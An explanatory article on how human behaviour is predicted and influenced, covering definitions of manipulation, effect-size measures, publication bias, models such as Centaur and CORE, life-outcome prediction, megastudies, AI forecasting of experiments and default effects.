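# The predictability of human behaviour and susceptibility to manipulation

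## What counts as influence and how its strength is measured

Human choices are regular enough that other people can often predict them and sometimes change them. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and computer scientists study both possibilities, as do retailers, campaign managers, public officials and swindlers in their own ways. Influence, the broadest term in the field, is any act or design that changes what a person believes or does. It includes both a warning shouted to a driver and a forged letter from the bank. The hard cases lie between those two, where nobody uses force and it is unclear whether anybody has lied.

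### One page, several kinds of influence

Suppose an online newspaper sells access for £8 a month or £60 a year and wants visitors to choose the annual plan. The sign-up page states, correctly, that twelve monthly payments come to £96. The box beside the annual plan is already ticked. Above both plans, a clock counts down ten minutes to the end of the "offer", but the price will not change, and reloading the page restarts the clock.

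The price comparison is persuasion, meaning influence through messages or conversation. It is rational persuasion because a visitor can check the sum and decide whether a year of news is worth having. Definitions of persuasion vary. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses the word only for offering reasons that people can evaluate. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence by two economists, applies it to any message from a sender with a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, informative or not.

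The tick changes the choice architecture, the way the options are arranged and presented, by making the annual plan the default, which is what a visitor gets without making an active choice. This is a nudge if the designer means it to steer people without banning options or changing prices much. It may also be a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users into choices that serve the designer and that they would not otherwise make. Whether it is one depends on the visitor. A daily reader who wanted the annual plan anyway loses nothing, but the tick is a dark pattern for somebody who came for one article and paid £60 through inattention.

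The clock is an example of deception. *Manipulation*, a 2025 book by the legal scholar Sunstein, follows the standard definition of deception as intentionally causing other people to hold false beliefs. Lying is narrower because it requires a statement that the speaker does not believe. The publisher could deceive without lying by advertising "£60 a year" and leaving out a compulsory account fee.

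Coercion works through force or the threat of it, and nothing on the page does that. Sunstein extends the term to cover an employer who threatens to fire people, so a boss who told staff to subscribe or lose their jobs would be openly coercing them. Manipulation is usually distinguished from both coercion and rational persuasion, but philosophers disagree about how many of the forms of influence between the two it covers.

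### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The clock fits this definition because visitors do not realise it is a sham, and Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. The price comparison does not fit. The tick is harder to classify because it is in plain sight but works through inertia, and few visitors will notice that it had any effect. It looks more like a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level, which Susser and colleagues call "plausibly manipulative", than like nutrition labels, which they do not consider manipulative.

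The publisher might also add a refusal button that reads "No thanks, I don't care about the truth". Any visitor can tell that the button is meant to make them feel guilty. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert influence, and they argue that people can weigh an influence they know about like any other consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the difficulty that people call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation even though they are hard to miss. This seems right as a point about how people use the word. A son, for example, can know that his father is sulking to get his way and still give in.

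In *Manipulative Actions*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain norms: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. The clock is meant to create a false belief and unwarranted hurry, and the refusal button is meant to create undeserved guilt. Both therefore count as manipulation, though the clock works covertly and the button openly. The tick probably doesn't count, because a visitor who pays through inertia need not believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate.

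Philosophers disagree about whose norms determine whether influence is manipulative. Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's own view of what is faulty, while other philosophers prefer an objective standard. Suppose a manager has falsely convinced a web designer that a price will rise when the countdown on her page ends. On the 1996 account, she manipulates nobody, although every visitor ends up with the same false belief as if she had known the claim was false.

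Pressure that tricks no one is another problem. If the site shows the same pop-up on every visit, the reader may subscribe just to get rid of it, without any change in belief. Noggle's Mistake Account of 2025 covers such cases by adding a second kind of mistake, the akratic choice, in which people act against their better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether all manipulative pressure works by causing such choices.

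*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice, and it makes manipulation a matter of degree. The clock ranks high because its ten-minute limit leaves little time for thought. The refusal button ranks lower because it appeals to guilt but still leaves visitors all the time they want.

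The pre-ticked box mostly passes Sunstein's test. Sunstein argues that life is impossible without defaults, that people reject defaults they really dislike when opting out is easy, and that setting a default is not manipulative if whoever sets it hides nothing. But the fact that some defaults are unavoidable does not justify every use of them. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a packed subway train who cannot avoid bumping into other passengers but is still not entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The newspaper could also have avoided setting a default by leaving both boxes empty.

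A newer definition, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), drops "sufficiently" and describes manipulation as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This makes the moral objection clearer, but "respect" is no easier to measure.

On all three accounts, the clock is manipulative and the price comparison is not, but the accounts differ on the tick and the refusal button. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will ever fit every case. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people debating the ethics may argue past each other if they tacitly mean different things by the words. Researchers also disagree about what manipulation does to its target. Susser and colleagues regard the threat to autonomy as its deeper harm, whereas *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, maintains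 that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs empirical proof. Legal definitions add further tests.

A trial can show that the clock raises sales, but whether it manipulates visitors depends on facts that sales figures do not measure, such as what visitors noticed, what they believed and how long they thought.

### Prediction, change and harm

Three claims need separate evidence, though public discussion tends to treat them as one: that behaviour is predictable, that outsiders can change it, and that outsiders can get people to act against their own interests.

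A publisher can predict with near certainty that a subscriber who has renewed every January for fifteen years will renew again. The publisher can't infer from this whether a countdown clock or a pre-ticked box would change what she does, and the habit that makes her predictable may well make her hard to influence.

Influence can also change behaviour without causing harm. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an early study in which the political scientist Harold Gosnell gave 3,000 people a card reminding them of the need to register to vote and gave 2,700 others no card. Registration was 42% among those who received the card and 33% among those who did not. The card changed behaviour, and it is difficult to see whom it hurt. Gosnell did not need to know which people would respond, so an outsider can change a group's behaviour without being able to predict any one member's.

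Evidence of harm has to show that people ended up worse off by their own standards. Sunstein describes a possible example in which banks, after a new rule from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, using the fear of loss to sell a costly service. The number of customers who signed up would show only that the wording worked. To show harm, a researcher would want to know what fees those customers went on to pay, and what they would have chosen if they had seen the costs and had time to think.

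Manipulation also does not always leave people worse off. Sunstein gives the example of a salesman who manipulates someone into buying a car that the buyer ends up enjoying very much. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes "process harm", the damage done by subverting someone's reasoning, from "outcome harm", which depends on where the person ends up. Honest persuasion can also lead to a bad outcome, as when an accurate price comparison persuades someone to buy a year's news subscription that they never use.

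### Measuring an effect

The publisher cannot learn the clock's effect just by comparing visitors who saw it with visitors who did not, because the site might, for example, show it only to newcomers, who buy less whether or not they see it. In a randomised experiment, a computer randomly chooses which visitors see the clock. With enough visitors, the two groups will be alike in nearly everything else, so the difference in their purchases estimates the treatment effect, which is how much the clock changes purchases from what they would have been without it. If the visitors are real customers spending their own money, this is a field experiment.

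Suppose 40% of the control group choose the annual plan, compared with 48% of the group that sees the clock. Researchers can report this result in several ways. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023), a chapter of a handbook for medical reviewers, lists most of the standard measures. Another measure, the persuasion rate, comes from economics.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
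|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 48 − 40 | 8 points |
| Relative rise | 8 ÷ 40 | 20% |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ 0.08 | 12.5 people per extra sale |
| Persuasion rate | 8 ÷ (100 − 40) | 13.3% |
| Odds ratio | (48 ÷ 52) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) | 1.38 |
| Standardised effect (d) | ln(1.38) × √3 ÷ π | about 0.18 |

The persuasion rate is the share of people not already doing something who do it because of a message. When everyone in the treated group sees the message and nobody in the control group does, the formula is

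persuasion rate = (treated rate − control rate) ÷ (1 − control rate).

Forty of every hundred visitors would have bought the annual plan anyway. Of the other sixty, eight (13.3%) bought it because of the clock. The figure for Gosnell's card is almost the same, at 9 ÷ 67, or 13.4%.

When only part of the treated group receives the message, DellaVigna and Gentzkow also divide by the difference in exposure between the treated and control groups. In their illustration, a mailing reaches 10% of the treated group and raises turnout by one percentage point, and 80% of the group would have voted without it. The one-point rise therefore corresponds to a persuasion rate of 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

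The formula assumes that the message puts nobody off. Suppose the clock persuades ten visitors in every hundred to buy a plan but irritates two others into refusing one they would have bought. The net gain is still eight and the formula still gives 13.3%, although the clock persuaded ten of the sixty, or 16.7%. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) shows that with such a backlash the formula gives a lower bound on the true rate. This holds only when the data are clean, and Jun and Lee's earlier paper, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, finds that the measure in common use often overstates the causal rate.

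Researchers use the standardised effect, d, to compare studies that measure outcomes on different scales. For an outcome like minutes spent reading, d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. A yes-or-no outcome needs a conversion, and the one in the table treats each purchase as the result of a continuous leaning towards buying. Dividing the 8 points directly by the standard deviation of the yes-or-no answers gives 0.16 instead of 0.18, so d depends partly on the method chosen. The groups overlap heavily with either value. With a d of 0.18, a random visitor who saw the clock has about a 55% chance of leaning further towards the annual plan than a random visitor who did not.

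A single measure can make an effect look larger or smaller than it is. A one-point rise from 5% to 6% is a 20% relative increase and a persuasion rate of about 1%, while a one-point rise from 95% to 96% is a relative increase of about 1% and a persuasion rate of 20%. Sunstein counts it as mild manipulation when officials announce that a risk will "triple" if it is going from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Readers of research on influence therefore need both underlying rates.

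### Chance and publication bias

Small experiments give imprecise estimates. With 100 visitors in each group, an observed difference of 8 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 22, which is compatible with the clock reducing purchases. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to about 4 to 12. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the 95% interval excludes zero.

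That convention distorts the published evidence when journals use it to decide what to publish. Publication bias is the tendency of studies with striking results to be published more often than those without. Suppose the clock's true effect is only 2 points, from 40% to 42%, and 1,000 research teams each test it on 200 visitors per group. In studies of that size, a difference has to reach nearly 10 points to be significant. About 60 teams will find a difference that large in the expected direction by luck. If journals publish only those 60 studies, the average published effect is about 12 points, six times the true effect. About nine more teams will find a significant effect in the wrong direction, and publishing those as well only lowers the average to about 9 points.

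No one in this example has cheated. Larger samples are the main protection. With 5,000 visitors per group, about half the studies would find a significant positive effect, and the significant estimates would average 2.7 points.

A meta-analysis, which statistically combines many studies, has the same error if it includes only published studies, and adding more small studies of the same kind makes the wrong answer look more precise. Analysts can look for unpublished trials, or check whether small studies report suspiciously larger effects than big ones, and then adjust the average downwards. How far to adjust depends on assumptions about studies the analysts haven't seen, and the dispute over the average effect of nudges is largely about those assumptions.

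## How well human behaviour can be predicted

How predictable people are depends mostly on what is being predicted. A good model can usually predict which of two buttons a volunteer will press in a psychology experiment, and one can safely guess that most adults are at home at three in the morning. It is much harder to forecast what school grades a nine-year-old will get at fifteen, even for researchers who know thousands of facts about the child. The average result of an experiment on a large group can be easier to forecast than the behaviour of any single person in it.

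### Choices in laboratory tasks

In many psychology experiments a volunteer chooses over and over between two slot machines with unknown payouts and sees what each choice pays. A model of the volunteer gives each option a probability before every choice, such as 80% for the left machine and 20% for the right. Researchers score the model by the probability it gave to the option the volunteer actually chose. The usual score, the negative log-likelihood, is the average over all choices of

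−ln(probability given to the choice actually made).

Lower scores are better. If the volunteer goes left, the 80% forecast scores 0.22, and if she goes right, it scores 1.61. A model that always gives each direction a 50% chance scores 0.69. A forecast that gives a 1% chance to something that then happens scores 4.61, so the measure heavily penalises confident forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

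No model can bring the score down to zero, because people do not repeat their own choices exactly. A volunteer who faces the same two gambles many times might take the safer one 70% of the time, with no pattern in the exceptions. The best possible forecast gives the safer gamble a 70% chance every time, which predicts the choice correctly in 70% of cases and scores 0.61. The best accuracy any model could reach is called the noise ceiling. A model that scores 0.62 on this volunteer is therefore close to the best possible, even though its score looks barely better than that of a coin toss.

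Centaur is the best-known attempt to predict choices across many tasks at once. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024, *Centaur*) took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. On their choices, Centaur scored 0.44, where lower is better, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models of particular tasks. Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, while a score of 0.56 corresponds to 57%. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

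Those results were for new people doing familiar tasks, but Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks missing from its training data. When they changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets but kept its structure, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. The gap was larger when they added a third slot machine. Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98, not far from the 1.10 of blind guessing among three options. On logic problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. Both scores are poor, equivalent to giving the chosen answer probabilities of 19% and 15% respectively.

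Later work confirms that behaviour in new tasks is much harder to predict. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes fourteen smaller models trained on Centaur's data. On familiar experiments, the eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most fairly scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and with suitable settings a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Models of very different sizes would score this similarly if they were all close to the noise ceiling, and Oh and Gobet propose using such models to estimate it, but they concede that the training method could be the limit instead. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, the same eight models did worse and differed more, scoring between 0.788 and 1.033. Only three of the fourteen beat the best language model that had not been trained on human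 choices.

Two groups of critics found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions, or everything except the volunteer's earlier choices. This suggests that it continues a pattern of button presses without using the task. Oh and Gobet tested this explanation by hiding the content of the stimuli and feedback in 27 experiments while keeping the earlier choices. Their models lost about three quarters of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance, so continuing the pattern cannot be the whole explanation. There is also some evidence that Centaur's training transfers to other tasks. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) compared Centaur with Llama on nine studies in which people read computer code and answered questions about it. Centaur matched the pattern of human answers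 better and relied less on the participants' previous answers.

### A smaller model built from memory

Centaur predicts choices without explaining them. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) tried to do both with CORE, a model with only 452,608 parameters. They fitted it to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments.

CORE receives the transcript of an experiment as a sequence of phonemes, the sounds of speech, and passes it through six layers. Each layer has a memory that links cues, called keys, to contents. For every phoneme, a layer goes through four steps:

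1. It fades what is already in memory by a forgetting factor.
2. It looks up what the faded memory holds for the current key and subtracts this from the actual input. The difference is the prediction error.
3. It stores the prediction error under that key, scaled by a learning rate.
4. It compares a query with the stored keys and retrieves the contents of those that match.

The update in the first three steps is roughly

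new memory = forgetting factor × old memory + learning rate × prediction error × key.

The layer computes the key, the query, the forgetting factor and the learning rate from its current input, so the context determines what it stores and how quickly that fades. Roughly speaking, if a slot machine has always paid 5, another 5 adds almost nothing to memory, while a 9 produces a large error to record. After the sixth layer, CORE converts the result into a probability for each button.

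On 597,873 choices that Binz and Schulz had held back, CORE scored 0.44 per choice and Centaur 0.65 (lower is better), and CORE did better in 47 of the 62 studies. This comparison may favour CORE, because Binz and Schulz do not report refitting Centaur to the new collection, so CORE may have been trained on experiments that Centaur was not. Their comparison with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is fairer. The Transformer had a matching layout, scored 0.55 and did worse than CORE in all 62 studies.

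The researchers also ran CORE through simulated experiments and checked whether its choices showed the effects reported in the original studies. CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects, including all 11 on exploration and 10 of the 11 on learning from rewards, but only 7 of the 12 on language and social judgment. Because CORE had trained on choices from these same experiments, the total measures how well it captures known behaviour and is weak evidence of how well it would forecast a new study.

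Two of the effects that CORE did not reproduce matter for the study of influence. Wording changes people's judgments about moral dilemmas, and an inferior third product makes shoppers favour quality over price. Binz and Schulz suggest that many of the language and social tasks depend on knowledge people acquire outside the laboratory, while CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments. CORE is therefore better at predicting how people learn a task than how they respond to the way a choice is presented.

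Part of the remaining error may be real randomness in people's choices. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,392 people who played a game with two slot machines. After four compulsory plays, a player had either one free choice or six. With six choices left, trying the machine that looks worse can lead to better choices later, and players chose more erratically. Neural networks correctly predicted 81% of the first free choices when players had one, and 73% when they had six.

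If the erratic choices followed a hidden rule, flexible networks should have closed much of that gap. They did not, although adding the player's identity as an input narrowed it from 8 to 6 percentage points. The gap was already present in the first game, and players became more predictable as their six choices ran out. No such study can rule out an unrecorded cause, such as a passing thought, but an observer with the same records could not use that cause either, so the choice is effectively random to them.

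### Daily movements

The most quoted figure for predictability outside the laboratory is 93%. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) recounts that Song and colleagues published it in 2010 after analysing three months of phone records from 50,000 people. The figure is an estimated upper limit on how accurately any method could predict people's movements, not the accuracy of predictions the researchers made.

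*Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) outlines the method. Song and colleagues turned each person's records into a sequence of places and measured its entropy, the uncertainty about the next place that remains for somebody who knows the sequence so far. They then used a result from information theory, Fano's inequality, to convert entropy into a maximum share of correct guesses, Π:

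S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1).

Here S is the entropy in bits, N is the number of places the person visits, and H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a guess will be right. H(Π) equals −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). For someone who visits 50 places, a ceiling of 93% corresponds to an entropy of about 0.76 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

The 93% ceiling is so high largely because people stay put. If a commuter goes to work in the morning and comes home in the evening, predicting that she is wherever she was an hour ago is right in 22 of 24 hours, or 92% of the time, but misses both journeys. The same method applied every ten minutes is right almost 99% of the time, but still misses both journeys. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) criticises the 93% figure for this reason, since it depends on the chosen units of time and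 distance. The paper reports a ceiling of about 71% for predicting movement from place to place.

Other researchers have also lowered the original figure. One group reached 81–85% by accounting for which places a person could get to in time. Lu and colleagues estimated 88% but found that simple forecasts beat this supposed maximum for some people, which they attributed to routines that changed during the study. The ceiling is therefore an estimate that assumes stable habits, and phone records show only roughly where people go. Even an exact ceiling would apply only to people's whereabouts, and would not show how well anyone could predict whether they will change jobs or whom they will vote for.

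### The course of a life

Researchers tested predictions about more consequential matters in the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running survey of more than 4,000 American families with children born around 2000. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams the data from birth to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The organisers withheld the true answers for some families and used them to score the entries.

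The best entries were not very accurate, and they were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model. For grades, the best R² was 0.19. R² is 0 for a forecaster who guesses the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect forecaster. At 0.19, squared errors are 19% smaller than if the forecaster had guessed the average, so the typical error is only about 10% smaller.

Plain accuracy would have made some of the other results look far better. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on scoring yes-or-no forecasts, reports that 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. Predicting "no eviction" for every family would have been correct about 94% of the time without identifying anyone at risk.

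The teams mostly got the same families wrong, whatever technique they used. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of research on prediction, takes this as a sign that some people are intrinsically hard to predict. Another possible explanation is that the survey, which all the teams used, left out important facts about those families.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out what the forecasts had missed. They chose many of the children because their grades had turned out much higher or lower than the best algorithm had predicted. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles did his online schooling for one term from the basement, where he often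 played video games. The survey happened to cover that term, and he reported a grade average of 1.75 on a four-point scale instead of the predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it.

In other cases the cause already existed when the researchers collected their data. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. The survey did not record this help, and Lola's average of 3.75 was higher than the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had told the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the most negative answer available, but it did not show that the two fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The algorithm predicted 2.71 for her and she got 1.25.

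Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is how far the forecast is from the true average outcome for those people. Better algorithms and data from more families can reduce only the learning error. Asking more questions can reduce the irreducible error, but it makes learning harder. Even if all 12,942 pieces of information in the survey were yes-or-no answers, they would allow more combinations than there have ever been people, and the teams had 2,121 children to learn from.

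"Irreducible" applies only to a particular forecasting task. Bella's father died after she was nine, so no survey at that age could have recorded his death, though one at fourteen could have. The Challenge is thus strong evidence about using survey answers to forecast six years ahead, but much weaker evidence about predicting next term's grades, or about what somebody could infer from a complete record of a child's messages and purchases. The length of the track record probably matters too. *Predictability of Complex Systems* reports that forecasts of scientists' careers have much larger errors for junior researchers than for senior ones.

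### Why groups are easier to predict than individuals

A forecast can be unreliable for each person but accurate for the group. If 1,000 visitors to the newspaper's sign-up page look alike in the publisher's data and each has a 40% chance of buying the annual plan, the best guess about any one of them is that they won't buy. That guess will be wrong for about 400 people. But in 95% of such groups, between 370 and 430 people will buy, so the publisher can plan its revenue without knowing which visitors will subscribe.

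This works because individual surprises, such as one visitor's expired credit card and another's pay rise, cancel out. Averaging over many people removes most of what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error, provided that the surprises are independent. It doesn't reduce learning error. If the true chance of buying is 25%, the forecast will be wrong by about 150 buyers, and a larger group won't help. Averaging also doesn't protect against an event that affects everybody, such as a rival newspaper halving its price.

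Predicting the average effect of an intervention is a group forecast of this kind. Predicting which people will respond to it is a separate problem, because nobody can observe the same visitor both with and without the countdown clock.

### The results of interventions

A famous test of such forecasts took place in American gyms. It was a megastudy, which *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at once in one large sample, with the same objective measure of success. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) covered 61,293 members of a fitness chain. Thirty scientists, working in small independent teams, designed 54 four-week digital programmes to encourage exercise.

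Of these programmes, 45% significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful offered tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

Collins (2022), in the critical blog post *Megastudy scepticism*, reports that the control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week on average and that the successful programmes added between 0.14 and 0.40 visits. Behavioural practitioners, public-health academics and lay people all expected effects about ten times too large. Collins accepts this but thinks it premature to conclude that they could not rank the programmes. Each forecaster assessed only three programmes, so most could not compare similar ones, and each programme received only five forecasts from practitioners.

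The experiment was also too imprecise to establish a ranking. Most programmes had fewer than 1,000 participants, and only 13 differed significantly from any other programme. This creates another kind of noise ceiling, because even a forecaster who knew every true effect would often disagree with a measured order that depended partly on luck. The judges' tenfold overestimate is the firmer finding, but it did not recur in a later megastudy of 22 messages encouraging vaccination. Lay people who were shown every message came close to the true average effect, and their forecasts correlated at 0.6 with actual vaccination rates. The forecasts of the scientists who had designed the messages did not correlate with the results, and neither group identified the best message.

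Language models have since come to rival human forecasters. In an early test, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials of 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated answers between conditions to predict each experiment's effects. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which matched or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues found that GPT-4's forecasts for a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the forecasts of 119 experts.

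A high correlation shows that a forecaster ranked the effects roughly correctly, but not that it got their sizes right, since doubling every forecast would leave the correlation unchanged. *The AI interviewer* cites a test in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a reminder might help new gym members but not regulars. More training on human data may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had never seen, its predictions were 26% closer to the actual spread of answers than those of the same model without this training.

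The newest test uses much more recent models and asks them to forecast the size of effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked for numerical forecasts, without internet access. To prevent the models from recalling the answers, Vivalt used only results first made public after each model's training data ended. The latest part of the sample has 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. The table gives the mean squared error on those questions, in squared standard deviations of the outcome.

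| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was about half what it would have been if it had predicted no effect every time. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. For the newspaper's annual plan, which 40% of visitors buy without the clock, that would be an error of about 2.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an 8-point effect from no effect but too large to distinguish it from a 6-point effect. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with about 80% of the results falling inside the ranges predicted to contain 80% of them.

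Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the experiments' results, which no forecaster could foresee. Correcting for this lowers GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error to about 0.015 in the studies that allow the calculation. The sample is only 21 papers, and a few with large misses account for much of the total error. Still, this record is better than the gym forecasts would suggest. One likely reason is that Vivalt's questions cover very different interventions and outcomes, so a forecaster can do well by telling strong interventions from weak ones, whereas the gym judges had to choose between dozens of similar programmes with small effects.

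### When people believe that they have been predicted

A prediction can also change the behaviour it concerns. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

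In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the guaranteed dollar when told that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when told that a random wheel had filled the box. In a second study of 601 people, 42–45% gave it up when told about an AI and 15% when told about a random process. No AI had actually predicted anything, so being told that one had was enough to produce the difference. A short chat with an AI system beforehand had no effect.

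Giving up the dollar can be reasonable. Someone who trusts the predictor may treat her own choice as evidence of what is in Box B. If she takes only that box, the AI probably foresaw it, and the $3 is probably there. If she believes the prediction is right with probability p, her expected payoff on this reasoning is 3p dollars for Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars for both, so Box B alone is worth more only when p is above two thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which is below that threshold, and those who left the dollar did not clearly trust the AI more than those who took it. Belief in the predictor's accuracy therefore does not fully explain the choice. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how strongly they feel bound to do what they expect themselves to do.

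Predictions by human experts have this effect too. In imagined situations such as a job interview, 37% of choices followed the same pattern when a human expert had made the prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

In the last study, participants played five rounds and saw the supposed prediction after each one. The AI's "accuracy" rose from 51% to 59% although its predictions never changed. The rise came from the group in which the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes. Box B was therefore always empty for this group, and anyone who noticed this had good reason to take the dollar. This is a simpler explanation for much of the rise than the self-fulfilling prophecy Naito and Shirado propose. More surprisingly, 31% of that group still chose the empty box alone in the fifth round.

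## Defaults and other nudges

In 2003 the psychologists Johnson and Goldstein asked volunteers to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors there. When donation was the default, 82% agreed to it, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% of them agreed. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cite these figures as a reason for the popularity of defaults among policymakers. The figures also suggest that the donation default added very little. Most of the gap came from the opposite default, which held back people who would have agreed if asked to choose.

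### Three ways a default can work

The simplest explanation is that keeping a default takes no effort. A default can also look like a recommendation. A visitor to the newspaper's sign-up page may assume that the publisher ticked the annual plan because it suits most readers. Finally, a default can become the reference point from which people judge the alternatives. A visitor who starts with the annual plan sees a switch to monthly payments as losing a £36 saving, while one who starts with the monthly plan sees a switch as losing the freedom to cancel. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so both keep the plan they started with.

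The publisher could find out which explanation is right by testing altered versions of the page. Each version would randomly tick either the annual or the monthly plan for each visitor, and its default effect would be the difference in sales of the annual plan between the two groups of visitors.

| Change to the page | If the default saves effort | If it looks like a recommendation | If it sets the reference point |
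|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors must click once to confirm either plan | Effect disappears | Effect stays | Effect stays |
| A notice explains that a computer ticked the box at random | Effect stays | Effect disappears | Effect stays |
| The page calls the ticked plan "yours" and lists what a switch would give up | No change | No change | Effect grows |

If the notice about the computer cut the effect in half, for example, about half of the effect would have come from the apparent recommendation. The test needs many visitors because a change in an effect is harder to detect than the effect itself.

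Existing studies provide less direct evidence. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 default studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.68. An effect of that size would raise the share of visitors who buy the annual plan from 40% to about 70%. Defaults had larger effects in studies where they seemed to work as a recommendation or a reference point. Whether they seemed to work by saving effort made no detectable difference, but the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.34 to 0.24, so effort may still matter a good deal. Both results come from comparing studies that also differed in many other ways.

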